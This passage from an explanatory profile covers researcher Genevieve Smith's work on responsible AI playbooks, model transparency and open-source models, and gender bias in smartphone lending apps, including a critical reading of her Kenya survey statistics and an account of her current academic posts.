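All the data are also self-reported, so people may exaggerate how responsibly they behave. "Taking action to protect data privacy" could mean anything from a serious review to a quick look at the terms of service. Some interviewees joined on the recommendation of others, which may have attracted people unusually interested in the subject. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company passed the interview invitation to its staff and partners, with a promise that it wouldn't see the answers.

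The team turned the findings into a playbook with five steps for business leaders and five for product managers. Leaders should, for example, write policies and change what they reward. Product managers should assess a model's risks before choosing it, test products for weaknesses and keep a record of small responsible acts to show in performance reviews. That last step is a clever response to the problem of promotions, but it only works if reviewers care about those acts. Smith writes that product managers at Google and elsewhere tested the playbook, but doesn't say whether it changed how they worked.

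### Transparency and open models

Several interviewees complained that they couldn't see how the models they used had been trained. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), the Initiative's second playbook, addresses this problem, drawing on a survey of 400 users, developers and policymakers around the world. When asked what they most needed from transparency, 73 percent chose trust that an AI system is accurate, and 49 percent chose privacy and data protection. Only 32 percent of the ordinary users had opened a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its limits.

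Smith and Luka therefore advise companies to put the information in the product itself, through citations, step-by-step reasoning and signs of how confident the system is. Citations are probably the most useful of these, because a user can check them. A model can sound confident and still be wrong, and the reasoning it writes out may not match how it reached the answer.

Another way to make AI more transparent is to publish the models. Smith and 23 others co-wrote a position paper on this, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which was presented at a leading machine learning conference. They examined 40 language models from 2019 to 2023. Developers had published the models themselves about as often as not, but had usually withheld the data used to refine them and the tests used to check their safety. A product manager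 could therefore download an "open" model without being able to check how it had been refined or tested.

The 24 authors conclude that developers should release generative models openly, with safeguards, in the near to medium term. Outsiders could then check the models for bias and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. The main difficulty is that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Their argument covers only the period before some technical advance makes AI dramatically more capable. AI has improved so quickly since 2024 that people could reasonably disagree about whether that period is over.

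### Smith's co-authors

According to the paper on the dialect study, Eve Fleisig, Smith, Madeline Bossi, Ishita Rustagi (Smith's colleague from the business school) and Xavier Yin jointly designed and carried out the research. The paper doesn't specify the role of the sixth author, Dan Klein. Smith and Natalia Luka share lead authorship of the product manager study.

The papers give these affiliations for her main co-authors:

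| Co-author | Work with Smith | Latest affiliation found |
|---|---|---|
| Eve Fleisig | Dialect study, language ideology paper | UC Berkeley, June 2026 |
| Xavier Yin | Dialect study, language ideology paper | UC Berkeley, June 2026 |
| Madeline Bossi | Dialect study | UC Berkeley, 2024 |
| Dan Klein | Dialect study | UC Berkeley, 2024 |
| Natalia Luka | Product manager study, transparency playbook | UC Berkeley, June 2026 |
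| Jessica Newman | Product manager study | UC Berkeley, June 2026 |
| Brandie Nonnecke | Product manager study | UC Berkeley, June 2026 |
| Merrick Osborne | Product manager study | Cornell University, June 2026 |
| Brian Lattimore | Product manager study | Stanford University, June 2026 |
| Brent Mittelstadt | Product manager study | University of Oxford, June 2026 |
| Francisco Eiras | Open-source paper | University of Oxford, 2024 |

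According to a list of speakers that CITRIS Policy Lab (2024) published in March of that year, Nonnecke directed the lab, which is part of UC Berkeley, and Newman directed the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Newman also co-directed the university's AI Policy Hub, where Smith has served as interim co-director.

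## What did her doctoral research find, and what does she argue now?

Smith studied part-time for her Oxford doctorate while working at Berkeley. In her thesis, *The Gendered Algorithm* (Smith, 2025), she asks whether alternative lending apps reduce or reinforce the gap between women's and men's access to credit. These smartphone apps use phone data and machine learning to decide whether to lend to people without a credit history. She first planned to study apps in India, according to Oxford TMCD. She eventually interviewed people in the industry in several countries and surveyed the customers of one lender in Kenya. Oxford's catalogue entry for the thesis lists one funder, the Horowitz Foundation for Social Policy.

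### How an app turns phone data into a credit score

Smith interviewed 25 executives, data scientists and investors between August 2023 and February 2024, 72 percent of them men. She reports the interviews under pseudonyms in a paper with the same main title as her thesis, *The Gendered Algorithm* (Smith, 2025). Most of the more than 160 people she invited did not take part, so those least comfortable discussing their lending may be missing.

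An applicant downloads the app and lets it read data on her phone. The lender wants to estimate her ability and willingness to repay. Text messages about bank or mobile money payments can indicate her ability by showing how much she earns and spends, and how steady her income is. To assess her willingness, a lender might look for gambling apps, count her loan apps or give her a psychological test.

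The lender also needs to know which of these details predict repayment. Some companies enter a new market by making small loans almost at random and seeing who pays them back, while others use records of past borrowers. A machine learning model then looks for patterns. Dante, who works for a company that builds such models, said customers with more than 12 finance apps tend to be over twice as risky as those with fewer than five. People who take a lot of selfies also tend to repay less reliably. Dante's company uses these patterns to score new applicants without trying to explain them, and the lender uses the score to decide whether to lend, how much and on what terms.

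Many of the companies call their models "gender blind", meaning that gender isn't an input. Sarah, an executive at a lender in East Africa, said this gives everyone "a very level playing field".

But as with hiring software, leaving out gender doesn't stop a model from favouring men. If men more often have formal jobs, a model that rewards steady pay will give them higher scores. A woman's phone may also show little of her household's money if her husband manages it. And because fewer women have smartphones, the model may have learned mostly from men's data. Several interviewees acknowledged some of these problems, and one said housewives would probably find it harder to get larger loans.

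Smith calls this pattern "encoded gender norms", meaning existing gender inequalities that an AI system reproduces because its designers didn't consider gender. She thinks it can become self-fulfilling. For example, a woman with a low income gets little credit, so she can't expand the business that would have raised her income.

### Do the apps discriminate against women?

Interviewees told Smith that women received fewer and smaller loans than men but were better at repaying them. Women made up 20 to 30 percent of borrowers at two Indian companies, about 35 percent at Sarah's company, and close to half at companies in Mexico and the Philippines. Smith points out that the gap was wider in countries with more gender inequality.

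No company gave her its raw data, and the share of borrowers who are women doesn't show how often a lender approves women who apply. If 30 women and 70 men apply and the lender approves them all, only 30 percent of its borrowers are women. Interviewees said that fewer women applied, but not whether women were offered smaller loans or chose them.

Smith sees a sign of possible discrimination in women repaying better but receiving less credit. An invented example shows why this pattern doesn't prove that lenders hold women to a higher standard.

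Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Of 100 women who apply, 40 have a 96 percent chance and 60 have a 70 percent chance. Of 100 men, 60 have an 85 percent chance and 40 have a 70 percent chance. The lender approves 40 women and 60 men, and the approved women repay more often than the approved men, even though everyone faced the same threshold. To find out whether a lender set a different threshold for women, researchers would need to compare women and men who only just qualified.

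Women may also repay better because they borrow less, since someone with $60 to spare can repay $50 but not $100. Smith's interviewees indicated that women repaid better whatever the size of the loan, but she had no loan records to check this against.

Her argument about gendered proxies is a good reply to the first objection, because applying the same threshold to everyone isn't enough if the predictions are poor. Suppose 20 of the 60 rejected women sell goods for cash and have a 90 percent chance of repaying, while the other 40 have a 60 percent chance. The average is still 70 percent, so the model is right about the group as a whole. But the women's phones hold no record of the cash sales, so the model can't pick out the 20 good borrowers, and the lender rejects all 60. Smith adds that a formal job may be relevant to a mortgage but is a much weaker sign of whether someone can repay a small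 loan.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) also warn that models can favour some groups even when they leave out gender and race. They audited an American lender using data on individual loans, a kind of evidence the interviews lack.

One possible remedy is to let the model take gender into account. USAID (2024) summarised a test that used purchases through a delivery app to predict repayment and allowed the predictors to differ for women and men. In preliminary results, this widened women's access to credit without raising default rates. Lenders can't do this everywhere, and one interviewee told Smith it would be illegal in India. Smith wants companies to audit their results by gender, which would require some to start collecting gender data, but she doesn't go as far as recommending that their models use it.

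Her other reply concerns profit. Two large companies told her they estimate a customer's "lifetime value", the revenue they expect from interest, fees and future loans, minus the cost of finding and serving the customer. Suppose 100 women borrow $50 each and 100 men borrow $100 each, all at 10 percent interest. If two women and five men repay nothing, the lender makes $390 from the women and $450 from the men before other costs. A model that ranks customers by profit could therefore rank the men higher, even though more of them default.

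However, the lender in this example earns more per dollar from the women, so it should raise their limits if they would repay larger loans just as reliably. Smith calls the lending gap a "market inefficiency", which doesn't fit easily with her point about profit. Lenders aren't missing an opportunity if lending less to women is profitable, and the profit motive should help to correct the gap if it isn't. The two explanations could be true of different lenders. Smith presents profit only as a possible factor, though she cites research on a Chinese lending platform where machine learning led to higher interest rates for women, who weren't riskier borrowers but were less likely to be put off by higher rates.

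Most of the companies believed their models were fair without systematically testing them on different groups. John, a chief executive, objected to "social justice warriors" who want equal lending to men and women, arguing that a loan someone can't repay does harm. Smith accepts this in the thesis and says fairness doesn't have to mean equal loans. She asks lenders to state which definition of fairness they use and what they give up by choosing it.

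### The Kenya study

Smith told Dimagi that rural women in her Kenya study were more than five times as likely as others to be left without a loan. The gap remained when she controlled for other variables. The result comes from a survey of 342 users of one lender's app, 47 percent of them women. The lender, which Smith agreed not to name, sent the invitations to its customers' phones in April 2024. Smith paid each participant $3.

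She analysed the answers with logistic regression, a method that estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one characteristic while the others stay the same. She first compared rural women with everyone else, then controlled for employment, education, age and marital status, and then for use of loan apps and banks. A final model included gender and rural location separately, to test whether being a rural woman mattered beyond the separate effects of being a woman and living in a rural area. According to the thesis, even with the demographic controls, rural women were more likely to report getting no loan offer, and their access to banks and digital services didn't fully explain the difference.

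This striking result comes from very few people. Smith's percentages imply that the survey included about 22 rural women, and that only about 12 women, rural or urban, reported getting no offer. If a few of the women had answered differently, the estimate could change a lot. Like the fourteenfold figure in the product manager study, "five times" is probably a ratio of odds. If 5 percent of other users got no offer, five times the odds would mean that about 21 percent of rural women, or roughly five people, got none.

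The controls Smith lists don't include income or cash flow, which lenders use to score applicants. The app may have rejected these women because its data showed little money coming in. That would fit her argument about proxies, but the survey can't show whether the women would have repaid.

The other results on lending are weaker than the interviews suggest:

| Reported by survey participants | Women | Men |
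|---|---|---|
| Received no loan offer | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Average loan | $117 | $141 |
| Paid late | 38% | 46% |
| Defaulted | 11% | 15% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in offers, late payment and default, and the difference in average loan size was borderline significant. Women may well repay better, but this survey was too small to confirm it.

The participants also differed from most Kenyans. More than half had a university degree, compared with 3.5 percent nationally. About 36 percent of the women had borrowed from a bank, almost twice the national rate for women, so the app often reached people whom banks already served. Anyone who had deleted the app after a rejection wouldn't have received the invitation, so the survey may understate the lender's rejection rate.

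Women were about twice as likely as men to say they had needed help with the app (12.5 percent against 6 percent), but the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Smith accounted for differences such as education. She also analysed 234,740 Google Play reviews of the app. Among reviewers whose gender she could guess from their names, women mentioned "help" slightly more often than men.

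Some of the findings favour the apps. Self-employed women reported larger gains than other users in hopefulness, control over their money and financial decision-making, partly because they had fewer other places to borrow. Smith had no comparison group of people without loans, so she can't say how much of the improvement came from borrowing.

A Kenyan project is measuring whether lenders discriminate against women and may provide better evidence, with results due in 2027. Innovations for Poverty Action describes the project in *Digital Interventions to Address Post-Contract Harassment and Over-Indebtedness Fears Among Women Entrepreneurs*.

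### Her views on responsible AI

In the interview with Dimagi, Smith explained how her five groups of risks can serve as "lenses" for checking an AI system:

- **Fairness and bias:** whether the system works worse for some groups or repeats stereotypes about them.
- **Privacy:** how the organisation protects people's data and gets their consent.
- **Security and safety:** whether someone could break into the system or use it to cause harm, for instance with deepfakes.
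- **Transparency:** whether users understand how the system uses their data, and whether developers disclose how they built it.
- **Accountability:** who is responsible when something goes wrong.

She applies the same lenses to "AI for good" projects. She also counts the effects of AI on jobs and the environment as part of responsible AI.

Her lending research led her to argue that lending can become more inclusive but less equitable. If an app gives 30,000 women and 70,000 men their first loan, more women have credit than before, but the gap between women and men has grown. Whether women lost out depends on whether the lender could have reached more of them, for instance by offering loans through basic phones, as one East African company has begun to do.

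Smith thinks it is a mistake to let companies regulate themselves, because their duties to shareholders can conflict with the interests of vulnerable communities. Her interviews partly support this, since few of the companies tested their models for fairness. But she didn't compare lenders under strict and weak rules, so her research doesn't show which regulations would work.

She returned to regulation in 2026, when she organised and moderated an online panel for Stanford's Clayman Institute for Gender Research. The panel took place on 14 May, according to the blogger flotisserie's *Gender, Power and AI* (2026). According to the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*, Smith described a proposed Colorado law that would have made companies test for bias in AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, saying the law would force its chatbot to promote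 the state's views, although the bill didn't address speech. The US Department of Justice joined the suit, and the final bill was much weaker. Smith asked the panel how to pursue "evidence-based accountability" when the federal government treats efforts to reduce bias as ideological.

She doesn't think responsibility means refusing to use AI. She told Dimagi that she uses it for coding, editing and thinking through problems, and increasingly runs models on her own computer to protect her data. Her students may use it too, as long as they explain how and why.

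Smith described a "full throttle" race towards artificial general intelligence, mainly between the United States and China. Her main concern about it in the interview was environmental: the energy that data centres need, and which communities will suffer most. She also said the gains from building ever larger models were starting to level off, but AI has continued to improve rapidly. The safety problems she discussed were hacking, deepfakes and misinformation. She didn't say whether she thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control.

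### Image generators and the data cooperative

Smith is also studying gender bias in image generators around the world. She told Dimagi that these models can repeat and even exaggerate the stereotypes in their training data, but she didn't yet have figures to share.

Her team is creating a dataset of images of people doing things that are unusual for their gender where they live, such as men looking after children and women working as mechanics. The team plans to run the dataset as a data cooperative, in which the people who contribute images share control over how others use them. If the cooperative approves a use, contributors could also be paid.

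When she described the plan, the team was still working out how to run a cooperative across many countries. Members will need a way to make decisions together, and they may find it hard to withdraw an image once a company has trained a model on it. They will also have to decide what a fair image generator would produce. If few mechanics in a country are women, showing women in half the pictures of mechanics would counter the stereotype but misrepresent the country.

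At the Stanford panel, Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT said she didn't think feminist AI was possible under the industry's current economics, but she said smaller projects had changed who controls data. Smith's cooperative could become one of these successes, though it would need buyers before it could provide its members with an income.

### Her posts in late 2026

Smith is a postdoctoral research fellow at the Clayman Institute from 2025 to 2027, according to Stanford University. On 30 November 2026, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge listed her as an affiliate and described her as founding director of the Responsible AI Initiative and a member of Berkeley's professional faculty. Her undated Stanford biography also lists a research affiliation with Oxford's Technology & Management Centre for Development.

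Caribou, a digital development organisation, lists her as a visiting fellow on gender and AI. The page is undated and still lists a Berkeley post that she has left, so she may no longer hold the fellowship.

That Berkeley post was interim co-director of the AI Policy Hub, which trains researchers at the university to work on AI policy. CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* (2025) describes research by the Hub's six fellows that year, on subjects such as privacy and the use of AI in court. Smith still held the post in August 2025, according to Tech Policy Press, but the Minderoo Centre's page lists it as a past role.

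She was also the Responsible AI Fellow at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which has since closed. She was probably working with the agency by August 2023, when *Equitable AI Guide* (Alvarez and Rizzi, 2023) thanked her as a member of a team from USAID and the contractor DAI. She had left by September 2025, when she thanked her "prior" USAID colleagues in her thesis. She told Dimagi that the agency considered responsible AI when deciding which projects to fund, then helped recipients put it into practice.
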